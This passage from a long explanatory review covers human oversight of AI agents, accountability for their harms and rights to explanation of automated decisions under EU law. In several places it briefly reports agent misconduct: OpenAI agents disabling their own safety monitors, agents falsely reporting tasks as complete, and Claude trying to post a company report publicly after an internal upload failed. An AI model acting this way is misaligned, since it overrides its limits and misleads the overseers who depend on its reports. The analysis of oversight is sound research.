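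The experienced users also interrupted more, stopping the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops. Anthropic interprets the difference as a change of strategy, from checking each action before it happens, which leaves little to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stepping in when it goes wrong. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 per cent of interruptions. Another 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

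The figures fit that interpretation but don't prove it. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up. An interruption rate also doesn't measure whether users stepped in at the right moments. Over 90 per cent of turns ran without interruption, which could mean the work was fine or that nobody was watching.

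Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, offer a partial check from outside the company, using almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs. About 69 per cent of the sessions came from Claude Code. Users interrupted 4.5 per cent of turns and pushed back in another way in 45.7 per cent, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. So these developers pushed back about ten times as often between stretches of work as during them, much as Baum and colleagues recommend. However, developers who volunteer to publish their logs may be more careful than most.

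People also seem to think harder about plans than about single steps. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of requests to carry out an action but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed. Most of the actions were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users had stopped reading, although repeated requests can wear down attention. The rejections of plans are more informative, because they suggest that people do use a chance to set the direction beforehand. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced user approval with an automated check as the default for most individual subscribers and teams. The agent hands approval back to the user if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

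Anthropic argues from its usage data that regulators should not require people to approve every action, but should ask whether people can monitor the system and intervene. The company sells these agents and would gain from such a policy, and its own data give some reason for caution. Nearly half of the agent actions it sampled across its customers were in software engineering, where people can run a program to see whether it works. It estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions were irreversible. Conditions are much less forgiving for an agent that answers students and journalists. Even for software, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

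### Where the method can fail

A research leader who forgets to mention her students has made what Baum and colleagues call a specification failure, which means that the agenda is incomplete or unsuited to the job. They don't expect anyone to write a complete agenda, and they rely on inspection to fill the gaps. But somebody may be harmed before a gap is found. The first students the agent turned away lost a meeting, and only later ones benefited from the correction. She could reduce the risk by testing a draft agenda on simulated messages, as Baum and colleagues suggest, but she would have to think of including a student with an urgent request. Learning from mistakes is reasonable if they are small and she can repair them, but much less reasonable if a family loses its flat because of the first one.

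A good agenda can also lose its meaning when it is converted into software settings, which Baum and colleagues call translation failure. Suppose the agent's settings accept only lists of addresses, so "students come first" becomes "put university addresses first". The agent would then favour the parking office over a student who writes from a private account. Current products often give users few ways to express what they want. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which analysed five commercial agents in May and June 2026, found no way to set permission rules for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, could review actions automatically, but users had to turn this on for all tools or none. With such an agent, the research leader could not have left calendar changes to automatic review while approving emails herself.

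Even if the software holds the agenda correctly, the agent may not follow it, which is a compliance failure. In October 2026 OpenAI reported misconduct by two of its agents during internal coding jobs, but it had not determined whether they had followed instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). In an account of safety in long-running models, OpenAI also reported that its models remembered instructions less well as runs got longer, and that it used further training to improve this. Outside barriers can catch some of these failures. Anthropic describes a case at the company in which Claude, after an upload to an internal drive failed, tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. The check worked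 without a person watching, but someone had to foresee that company documents should not end up on public sites.

Inspection failure, the last on the list, happens when nobody really compares the record with the agenda. At 40 messages an hour, a 40-hour week produces 1,600 messages. Reading a random 5 per cent of them at a minute each would take the research leader 80 minutes. If four of the week's messages leaked a manuscript, her sample would miss all of them in about four weeks out of five. Listing every attachment and counting refusals by type of sender would work better, but she would have to know what she was looking for.

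The record may also mislead her. Baum and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which researchers tried to make working agents fail. Some agents reported a task as complete when it wasn't, so she needs logs of what the agent did as well as its account. Even with a good log, she may not read it closely. In a study by Baumann and colleagues, developers kept 65 per cent of the lines when agents wrote nearly all the code in a session, compared with 56 per cent when people and agents wrote it together. Baumann and colleagues can't tell whether the code was better suited to the task or the users were less careful. But code from the sessions in which agents wrote nearly everything introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote themselves.

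Some agents are difficult to supervise while they work. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found that users could not easily steer five of them after sending a request. The research leader using such an agent would have to get her agenda right before the work began, because she would have little chance to correct it halfway through.

### Answering for harm without fault

Baum and colleagues use these failures to work out who is accountable for the harm. The research leader is at fault if the agenda was careless or nobody read the record. If she did her part but the software lost or ignored her instructions, the provider is accountable. Accountability is hard to assign when everybody did well. In that case, the leader wrote a sensible agenda, revised it and inspected the record each week, but a confidential draft still leaked through an exchange that she had no reason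 to expect from the record.

They hold that she must answer for that too, and call this strict moral answerability. "Strict" comes from law, where some offences require no intention, recklessness or negligence. Being answerable means owing an explanation of one's reasons to people entitled to ask for it, such as the collaborator whose draft leaked. The research leader can be answerable without deserving blame. She might justify what happened by showing that the agenda was right and the agent acted properly within it. Or she might admit that the agenda had a gap but offer the excuse that she could not reasonably have known about it. Blame comes into question only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

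The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for what they had an opportunity to avoid. If the research leader could not have foreseen the leak, she had no chance to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues reply with co-author Maximilian Kiener's argument that there are two kinds of opportunity. She had none at the moment of the leak, but she had an earlier one, when she decided what precautions to take against leaks in general. She used it when she wrote the agenda and each time she revised it. This explains why the collaborator can come to her as well as to the software company. It is less clear why someone whose precautions were faultless owes more than sympathy and the facts, and a reader who shares Shoemaker's intuition may well remain unconvinced.

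Sharing this kind of responsibility doesn't reduce what each person owes. The research leader and the provider may each owe a full account of the same harm, so Baum and colleagues expect several people to be responsible, whereas other philosophers fear that nobody will be. Baum and colleagues leave open who should pay compensation.

The arrangement could still create another moral crumple zone, in which the research leader takes the blame for software she can't repair. Distinguishing between answering for what the software does and being to blame for it should prevent this, but the TU Delft simulations suggest that an angry collaborator may blame her anyway.

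### Moral luck and the illusion of control

Two research leaders could write the same agenda and inspect it equally well, yet only one of them might have a draft leak. Philosophers use the term moral luck for cases where people judge someone partly by results beyond her control. Baum and colleagues accept that their method shifts this luck without removing it. The result now depends on whether the agenda happened to cover the cases that came up, rather than on whether the agent happened to handle one message well. They reply that both leaders are equally answerable, since each has the same duties whatever the outcome, and that an excuse protects the unlucky one from unfair blame. In practice, though, only the leader whose draft leaked will have to explain herself.

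They take the illusion of control more seriously. A documented agenda and signed weekly reviews can satisfy an auditor even if the agent ignores the agenda and nobody reads the records behind the reviews. Baum and colleagues say that their requirements make such pretence easier to recognise but don't prevent it. For instance, an agenda should give reasons, and a reviewer should be able to see patterns across many actions. Their definition of tracking suggests a direct test, since an agent that follows the agenda must behave differently when the agenda changes. The research leader could have the agent process last week's messages twice, using a copy of the agenda with the rule about students and then one without it. If the agent declined the same meetings both times, the rule had no effect on those decisions.

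Baum and colleagues doubt that present agents meet their requirements in any demanding sense. When the stakes are high, they advise against using an agent until people can oversee it effectively. That advice rests partly on studies by people who were trying to make agents fail, which can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens in ordinary use. Still, the advice means that their position is not a general argument for letting agents act.

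Their account covers one person supervising an agent, not an institution like the benefits office. The office could still use the method by letting the software pay claims that meet every condition, forbidding it to refuse any, and having caseworkers check each month which families waited longest. But the research leader writes the agenda for her own correspondence and can change it on Friday if she dislikes the result, while the woman whose brother repaid a loan has no say in the office's agenda and doesn't see its logs. Baum and colleagues recognise that people in her position need a right to challenge the outcome and the means to use it. She also needs to know enough about the decision to identify what she could challenge.

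## The view that people are owed an explanation

The woman whose brother repaid a loan can contest the refusal only if she learns that the office counted the 900 euros as earnings. An explanation could also help her avoid the same problem next year, for instance by asking her brother to label his transfers. Philosophers have used both reasons to argue that people are owed an explanation, while European law mainly protects the ability to contest a decision.

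### The argument from autonomy

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, starts from people's need to prepare. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People shape their lives by their own goals partly by preparing for the decisions that matter most to them, such as whether they get a job or a college place.
2. To prepare, they need to know what affects those decisions.
3. An opaque system withholds that knowledge.
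4. So an opaque system that makes life-changing decisions undermines people's autonomy.

Step 3 follows from his definitions. He calls an AI system transparent to a person to the extent that she is in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes, and opaque to the extent that she isn't. On the account he adopts, one thing causally explains another if changing the first, while leaving the other causes alone, is accompanied by a change in the second or in its probability. If an applicant would have had a better chance of the job with stronger references and an otherwise identical application, the references help to explain the rejection. To grasp this, the applicant must know what the cause was and how changing it would affect the result, but not the mechanism. People understand that turning a volume knob makes a radio louder without knowing anything about the circuit.

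Step 2 is more open to dispute, and Vaassen defends it with an imaginary program called GOV-1, which selects candidates for all government jobs. Careful analysis has shown that no person or other program would choose better candidates. Rejected applicants can have their case reconsidered without AI, the government takes responsibility for mistakes, and the public trusts the program. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers on its questionnaire. A student who hopes for a government career can't tell whether to work for high grades or go abroad for a year. She also can't weigh that career against starting a family or learning the sitar, because she doesn't know what the career would require.

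The GOV-1 example is well chosen because something still seems wrong even after it removes the usual complaints about error, bias and lack of appeal. But it probably overstates the loss. Students have always planned careers without knowing how a selection committee would weigh their applications, and a student facing GOV-1 could at least look at the people it had selected before. Vaassen allows for this by treating transparency as a matter of degree.

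Some philosophers would also deny that missing information makes a person less autonomous. They think autonomy depends on whether her desires fit her rational beliefs, and a rational belief can be false. Vaassen replies that John Christman, who holds a view of this kind, accepts that a manipulator can take away someone's autonomy by feeding her distorted information. This supports Vaassen's case less than he suggests, because nobody is deceiving the applicants to GOV-1. He is more convincing when he says simply that it would be surprising if a lack of information could never undermine autonomy.

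Vaassen adds that people are less responsible for failing to reach a goal if they had no way of knowing how to reach it. A government that used GOV-1 could hardly tell a rejected applicant that she should have prepared better.

### How much must be explained

If people need explanations in order to plan, they need to know which changes to an application would reliably change the result. Vaassen imagines that a Twitter handle without numerals raises the chances of one narrow group of applicants by 0.02 per cent and makes no difference to anyone else. Nobody needs to know that, but if GOV-1 almost never selects people without a university degree, every school-leaver who wants a government job should be told.

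This standard requires much less than access to the program's code. Telling an applicant that her answers activated node 64879508, which inhibited node 45009783245, would not help her either, even if it were true. An organisation can instead leave the model closed and build what Vaassen, borrowing from other researchers, calls a glass box around the system. The organisation records how differences in the inputs correlate with differences in the outputs, then uses statistical methods to work out which inputs cause those differences.

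The standard requires more than current practice in one respect, because it applies before anyone has made a decision. A student, for example, needs to know what would happen if she applied in four years. Vaassen notes that a review of more than 100 texts on explainable AI found 28 aims, none of which was giving affected people the ability to influence outcomes.

He treats transparency as a means to autonomy and leaves open whether it has value of its own. His argument therefore gives little reason to provide explanations that nobody could use for planning. If a system rejected someone's application because of an event in her childhood, knowing this might spare her from applying again, but she could not change the result. She might still want to object that the event should not count.

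### A right to object with reasons

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, accommodates that objection. She bases the right on an interest in "informed self-advocacy", a person's ability to represent her interests and values to those who make decisions about her and to adapt her conduct to their rules. The ability to represent herself covers the childhood event, and the ability to adapt resembles Vaassen's concern with planning.

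In Vredenburgh's general account of rights, an interest supports a right if it is weighty and widespread, faces a standing threat, and can be protected with a tolerable burden. A right limits decision-makers' discretion. She argues that opacity seriously threatens informed self-advocacy, especially in hierarchical institutions that people have not chosen to join. The benefits office fits this description well. The claimant has only one office to apply to, and it can refuse her whether or not she accepts its methods, whereas a customer who dislikes a shop's secretive pricing can buy elsewhere.

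Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to causal and normative explanations based on rules. In the claimant's case, a causal explanation might be that the office treats undeclared deposits as earnings and that her 900 euros took her over the income limit. A normative explanation would give the office's reasons for the rule, for example that some people hide wages. Once she has the causal explanation, she can show that the money was a loan her brother repaid. If she also knows the reasons for the rule, she can argue that it catches people it was never meant for.

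The right to an explanation is limited by the burden of providing one. An office might reasonably owe a full explanation for refusing help with rent but only a line or two for moving an appointment. Whether the burden is acceptable also depends on how useful the explanations are, which researchers have to test in experiments.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way. Suppose a bank scores loan applications with this formula, in thousands of euros a year for income and thousands of euros for debts:

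score = 2 × income − 3 × debts

The bank approves applications that score at least 40. An applicant with an income of 35 and debts of 12 gets 70 − 36 = 34, so the bank refuses her. With an income of 38 she would have scored 76 − 36 = 40, and with debts of 10 she would have scored 70 − 30 = 40. The bank can therefore tell her truthfully that it would have approved her application if she had 3,000 euros more income or 2,000 euros less debt.

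If she paid off 2,000 euros last month and the bank's records are out of date, she now knows that the mistake decided the outcome and can ask for a correction. Otherwise she can choose whichever of the two routes suits her better. She doesn't need to understand the formula, and the method works just as well if the score comes from a model with millions of numbers in it.

Many such explanations report only the smallest change that would have been enough, but what counts as smallest depends on the measure. Reducing the debt is the smaller change in euros, while raising her income is smaller in percentage terms, at just under 9 per cent compared with almost 17 per cent for the debt. Neither measure shows which would be easier for her. Vaassen, drawing on a criticism by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, concludes that people should get several realistic options to choose from, though he isn't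 sure this is feasible.

The statement also assumes that everything else stays the same, which it may not. If she takes a better-paid job that requires a car, her income might rise to 38 while a car loan raises her debts to 14. Her score would then be 76 − 42 = 34, the same as before. The bank might also raise its threshold to 45 before she applies again, since it explained only its past decision and promised nothing about the next one.

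More seriously, she learns nothing about whether the rule is fair. She isn't told why a euro of debt weighs one and a half times as much as a euro of income, or whether the formula predicts repayment at all. A true explanation can even conceal unfairness. A second bank might use the same formula but subtract 6 points from anyone living in a particular district. A resident with an income of 38 and debts of 12 would score 34, while someone with the same finances across the street, just outside the district, would score 40 and get the loan. The bank could truthfully tell the resident that an income of 41 or debts of 10 would have been enough. She might then spend a year paying off 2,000 euros without ever learning that she had to because of her address.

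### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet case

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

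Article 15 allows her to ask the organisation for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision and about its significance and expected consequences for her. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this gave her a right to an explanation of her own case. In 2022, Vaassen followed scholars who thought it did not. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since decided that it does, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22).

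A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman, identified in the judgment as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment suggested that she could not afford it. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information she received showed her to have very good credit. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had broken the GDPR, but the company disclosed nothing more and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. When CK went to court again, a court-appointed expert thought she should get the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over about a year.

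The CJEU instead held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this, because most people could not understand them. But an organisation can't use a system's complexity as a reason not to explain it. The court in Vienna could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation much like the bank's.

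The district example shows why a counterfactual might not always be enough. The CJEU also requires an explanation to let the person understand which of her personal data the system used. The second bank's letter would fail that test if it left out her address, even if its figures for income and debts were accurate.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets meant it did not have to disclose more. The CJEU ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access wherever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit this.

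Explanations can reveal information that companies have reason to protect. If a competitor knew that the first bank used a straight-line formula with only two factors, it could work out the exact boundary between approval and refusal from one letter with two counterfactuals. Real credit models usually have many more factors, so a single letter would reveal far less.

The judgment bases the right to an explanation on people's need to express their point of view and contest the decision. This is closer to Vredenburgh's reasoning than to Vaassen's. The GDPR requires organisations to provide some information about the logic involved when they collect a person's data, but someone filling in GOV-1's questionnaire would get that information too late to spend a year abroad.

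### When a person signs the decision

The housing office could also argue that its decision was not based solely on automated processing, because a caseworker signed the claimant's refusal. An earlier CJEU judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA makes this argument harder. The law firm Arthur Cox's briefing *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The claimant could argue that a caseworker who spends two minutes on each file draws strongly on the software's recommendation. She might win, but the SCHUFA case concerned a score that one company supplied to another, and many combinations of human and machine work still fall outside the rule.

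The GDPR may also change. The European Commission has proposed amendments in a package called the Digital Omnibus, and EU governments agreed their position on the data protection changes in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). An early draft from the governments appeared to drop a proposed change to the structure of Article 22, a move the digital rights network EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Workers such as Uber drivers have used requests for their data to defend their rights at work.

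### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, which applies even if the software did not decide alone. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets an affected person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system of a kind listed in Annex III, which includes systems used in education, employment, law enforcement, migration and access to public benefits. Article 86 excludes the listed systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

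Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and EU or national law can make exceptions. It therefore mainly fills gaps left by the GDPR. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), a legal commentary, gives the example of decisions about public benefits, since officials often take part in them. It also warns that organisations may avoid the duty by arguing that their system performs only a preparatory or narrow procedural task and so isn't high-risk. Article 86 doesn't mention trade secrets, and it is uncertain how far deployers can rely on them.

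The AI Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, and the list of exceptions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* does not include Article 86, so formally the right already applies. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, because lawmakers postponed them in July 2026. An office could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. The claimant could reply that lawmakers did not postpone Article 86 itself. The text doesn't settle which of them is right.

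She may have to wait even longer if the office already uses its software. The amending regulation, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, exempts operators of high-risk systems that were in service before the new date, unless the system's design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. Until the legal position is clearer, it would be sensible for her to request an explanation under the GDPR too.

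### Are human deciders any clearer?

Critics of these rights point out that human decisions are opaque too. People accept verdicts without examining the judge's brain, and doctors prescribe treatments whose mechanisms they don't fully understand. John Zerilli and colleagues have therefore argued that demanding complete transparency from software is a double standard.

This is a good objection to demanding the code, but Vaassen asks only for about as much detail as a hiring committee might give by telling a candidate that her references were unconvincing. He asks the same of people and machines. He also recognises that a committee's stated reasons can be wrong. Members with an unconscious bias may mark down applicants with foreign-sounding names while believing that they are judging references. The applicants would then need to know that their names had counted against them, but the members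 couldn't tell them because they would be unaware of it themselves.

Software is easier to test than a caseworker. An office can run the same application through a model a thousand times with different names and count the refusals, whereas a caseworker would soon notice the repetition. A language model might give a plausible reason for each refusal, but the office would still have to vary the application to find out whether that reason affected the decision. The comparison with people seems to support asking for better explanations from human officials more than it supports accepting weaker ones from machines.

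### Gaming a disclosed rule

People may also exploit a rule once they know it. The bank's applicant could borrow 2,000 euros from her sister, without any paperwork, and use it to pay off part of her registered debt. Her score would rise to 40 even though she still owed as much as before. If she used her savings instead, she would get the same score but might be a safer borrower. The bank should welcome this kind of repayment, so disclosure does less damage when a rule measures what the bank cares about.

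Even a sound measure can become less informative once people know about it. Vaassen imagines students learning that GOV-1 favours members of debating clubs. They join for the sake of their applications, the clubs get worse at teaching debate, and membership is no longer much use for judging candidates. He also worries that disclosure could favour people who already have advantages. If attending an expensive private university improves an applicant's chances, publishing that fact mostly helps families who can afford the fees. Secrecy might not help other families much, though, since well-connected families often find out anyway.

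Vaassen accepts that such drawbacks can sometimes justify withholding information. If the benefits office published the rule that its software ignores deposits below 1,000 euros, someone with 2,700 euros of undeclared wages could take them in three payments of 900. But the office can keep its thresholds secret and still tell the claimant which deposit led to the refusal. She can then show that it was a loan, and a person hiding wages would gain little from learning which payment the office had already found.

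### Choosing among true explanations

The bank's refusal has several true explanations. The applicant's income was too low, her debts were too high, the threshold was 40, and she applied. Whoever chooses among them can choose the least embarrassing, as the second bank did by mentioning only income and debts. Vaassen prefers causes that hold across many situations and that the person could realistically act on. That would rule out "you applied", but it might also rule out her address if she can't afford to move. For Vredenburgh's purposes, the address matters most because it gives the applicant grounds to object. An explanation meant for both purposes would have to include the changes she could make and any factor she might reasonably think unfair.

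Explanations obtained from outside a model can also be false. Rudin warns that they may omit details that were crucial to the decision, or present a correlation as a cause. Vaassen replies that every explanation leaves things out, and that people should test whether a method is reliable for each use. This is reasonable, but it means an organisation can't meet its obligation simply by installing a program that generates explanations.

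Taylor (2023) goes further in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, arguing that the kind of explanation people have reason to want is difficult, if not impossible, to get from automated systems. She recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. The loan example suggests that she is too pessimistic about causal explanations, at least for simple systems. Normative explanations are harder to give. The benefits office can give its reasons for checking deposits because people chose that rule. If GOV-1 has learned to favour debating clubs, nobody chose the rule, and the government can only reply that candidates selected this way do better at their jobs. Some rejected applicants would accept that as a reason, especially if they could appeal, but others would feel that they had been given a statistic about other people.

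## The view that reliability and appeal matter more than explanation

Like Taylor, some philosophers and lawyers want to judge automated systems by their outcomes. They think tested performance and a working appeals process matter more than explanations. They would rather the benefits office spend its money on testing its software and hearing appeals than on finding out why the software recommended each refusal.

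### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made a well-known case for this view in 2019, using examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain. They have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Many patients would have suffered needlessly if doctors had waited for an explanation. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote calls this a consistency argument because it applies the same standards of evidence to machine-learning models as to medical treatments.

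London adds that explanations can mislead doctors when knowledge of the body is incomplete. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed cancer was less likely to return if they removed as much breast tissue as possible, and only clinical trials showed they were wrong. He accepts that explanations deserve more weight in structural engineering, where experts know most of what determines whether a bridge will stand. Experts in medicine often lack that knowledge, so he would choose the more accurate system even if nobody can explain it. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) traces the argument to the duty to prevent harm, since a less accurate system leaves more patients undiagnosed or sends more of them for needless tests.

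A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia is a harder case for London. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, which was true, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues therefore preferred a less accurate model that they could inspect and correct. London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under normal treatment, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs treatment. He wants every system to have a list of approved uses, like the one on a drug's label, and trials for each use. But a hospital would first have to notice that the data showed patients' risk under normal treatment, when its doctors wanted to know who needed treatment. That is easier to notice with a model the doctors can read.

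Testing is also harder in a benefits office than in a drug trial, where researchers can count how many patients survive. Assessors testing the benefits software have to establish which claims the office should have paid, by applying the law to each file and giving reasons. Testing therefore still requires explanations, but only for a sample of claims.

### When a process is reliable enough

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) try to explain what justifies trust in a system that nobody can see inside. They imagine a program, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses in a way hospital staff can't follow. Under their theory, computational reliabilism, staff are still justified in believing that a dose is right if the program is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. A reliable program's next results are more likely to be trustworthy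 than those of an unreliable program whose earlier results were right by luck.

To distinguish reliability from luck, they use four indicators that Durán and Nico Formanek had proposed for computer simulations. The benefits office could apply them like this:

- Verification and validation: Run the software on invented claims with known answers, then on past claims that experienced assessors have worked through by hand.
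- Robustness analysis: Change details that shouldn't matter, such as the day of the month on which a deposit arrived, and see whether the recommendation stays the same.
- A history of successes and failures: Ask other offices how the software has performed, including any that gave it up. Good results elsewhere are not enough, since Durán and Jongsma note that the cancer program Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.
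- Expert knowledge: Ask assessors whether a deposit in a bank account is a good sign of earnings in the first place.

The last of these might well have exposed the problem with repaid loans. Buijsman makes a similar point about a program that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. The program could do well on a technical test and still fail by this standard, because experts know that face shape is not a reliable sign of criminality.

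The theory doesn't specify how reliable a system must be. A program that got 70 per cent of chemotherapy doses right would be right most of the time, but no hospital should use it. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma say that trust comes in degrees and that others may add indicators or rank them. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán extends the theory to algorithms across the sciences. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), his later indicators include the social processes through which communities come to accept a system. Acceptance seems to be weak evidence of reliability, because several offices could adopt the same faulty product, each reassured that the others use it.

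Durán and Jongsma doubt that transparency can do better. To make an opaque program readable, engineers often build a second program that shows which inputs mattered. But users then have to trust the second program, which may leave out something important, and a third program built to check it would have the same problem. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. The regress also seems avoidable in simple cases, where an engineer can check an explanation by changing the input and running the program again. Durán and Jongsma should accept this check, since it is itself a test of reliability.

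They don't think a reliable result settles what to do. Suppose a program correctly finds that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups believe the program and want to keep the baby safe. Similarly, a caseworker could trust the software's estimate that most unexplained deposits are earnings and still think he should phone the claimant before refusing her.

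Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, object to the comparison with drugs. Aspirin works the same way every year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. Even an algorithm that stays the same can become unreliable when the world changes. In their example, a program learns that people in one postal area have more severe cancers because of a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes, but the program keeps overrating how severe their tumours are, and some patients have surgery they don't need. Doctors would find the error hard to spot because when these patients recover, the surgery seems to have worked. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal it. The benefits software could fail similarly if a new payment app made small transfers between friends much more common.

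Durán and Jongsma also worry about value judgements that might be hidden in an opaque program. A recommended course of chemotherapy may reflect a view about how much pain an extra month of life is worth, and the patient might not share it. They suggest showing her several treatments with their risks and letting her choose, which she can do without understanding the algorithm. This is a good answer for patients with several options, but it doesn't help the claimant, who can't choose between ways of counting her income.

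### Karlan and Kugelberg against a general right

Whether people have a right to an explanation is a separate question from whether reliability matters most. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases they do not. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason (roughly, the idea that those who hold power must justify its use in terms citizens can accept), and a right to a general explanation of a whole automated system. They conclude that each is unnecessary, impossible to fulfil, or not the best way to get people what they want from it.

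All three problems could arise in the benefits office. An explanation would be unnecessary if a senior assessor checked every refusal, phoned the claimant about the deposit and paid her. It would be impossible if the software combined thousands of details in a way nobody could put into words. And it would not be the best remedy if only one in ten wrongly refused families used the explanation to appeal, while changing how the software treats loans would get all the families paid.

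Vredenburgh's case for a right to explanation depends on the claim that people need explanations to protect their interest in informed self-advocacy. Karlan and Kugelberg deny that claim. They can agree that it matters whether the claimant can stand up for herself and still hold that other arrangements would usually protect her as well or better.

Cordasco and Véliz dispute a different premise, that the drawbacks of explanations are tolerable. Explanations must be true and independently checkable to help people stand up for themselves. But in some decisions people discover the right criteria only as they go, as a committee might when choosing an artistic director. Cordasco and Véliz argue that requiring full, checkable reasons in such cases makes the decisions worse, so self-advocacy can't support a general right to explanation. Their argument is weaker for housing benefit, where the law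 sets the criteria in advance. They also think legality, fairness and trust can each justify an explanation, and a claimant who believes the office misapplied the law could appeal to legality.

Karlan and Kugelberg also argue that advocates of a right to explanation are inconsistent, because they demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar ones elsewhere in science policy. For example, a health service may use a statistical model to set 50 as the starting age for cancer screening. Few people think it owes each 49-year-old an explanation of how the model arrived at that age. The comparison works for general rules, but the claimant's complaint is that the office got a fact about her wrong, not that a sensible rule leaves her just outside the limit.

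Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. These cases are probably much more common in some systems than in others. Rarity also seems a doubtful reason to deny a right that is easy to honour. Most prisoners in a well-run country are lawfully detained, yet all of them can ask a court to check, for the sake of the few who aren't. If the office already knows which deposit led to the refusal, it can easily add a sentence to the letter. Their argument is stronger where an explanation would require months of engineering.

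### Disclosure as work for the individual

Even an explanation that is easy to provide takes some effort to act on. The claimant has to read the letter, find her brother's transfer and write to the office, perhaps while her landlord is asking for the rent. If the software makes the same mistake about a thousand families, each of them has to do this work, even though one engineer could fix the cause. Lawyers raised doubts early on. In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale thought that a right to an explanation was probably the wrong remedy and had looked attractive partly because people were so alarmed about biased algorithms.

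*Autonomy in the Age of Transparency* (Votta, 2026), a master's thesis at Maastricht University, develops the objection for online platforms. It examines the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to disclose information about their recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts and videos people see. The Act also restricts dark patterns, interface designs that manipulate people's choices, such as boxes ticked in advance or subscriptions that are easy to start and hard to cancel (known as roach motels).

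Votta argues that disclosure can overload users with information while the designs that steer them stay in place. Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button, for example, can show a user why an advertiser targeted her, but the platform still earns its money by holding her attention and selling it. If she uses 20 services and spends ten minutes on each one's disclosures twice a year, that takes 6 hours and 40 minutes a year. A ban on pre-ticked boxes protects her even if she reads no disclosures.

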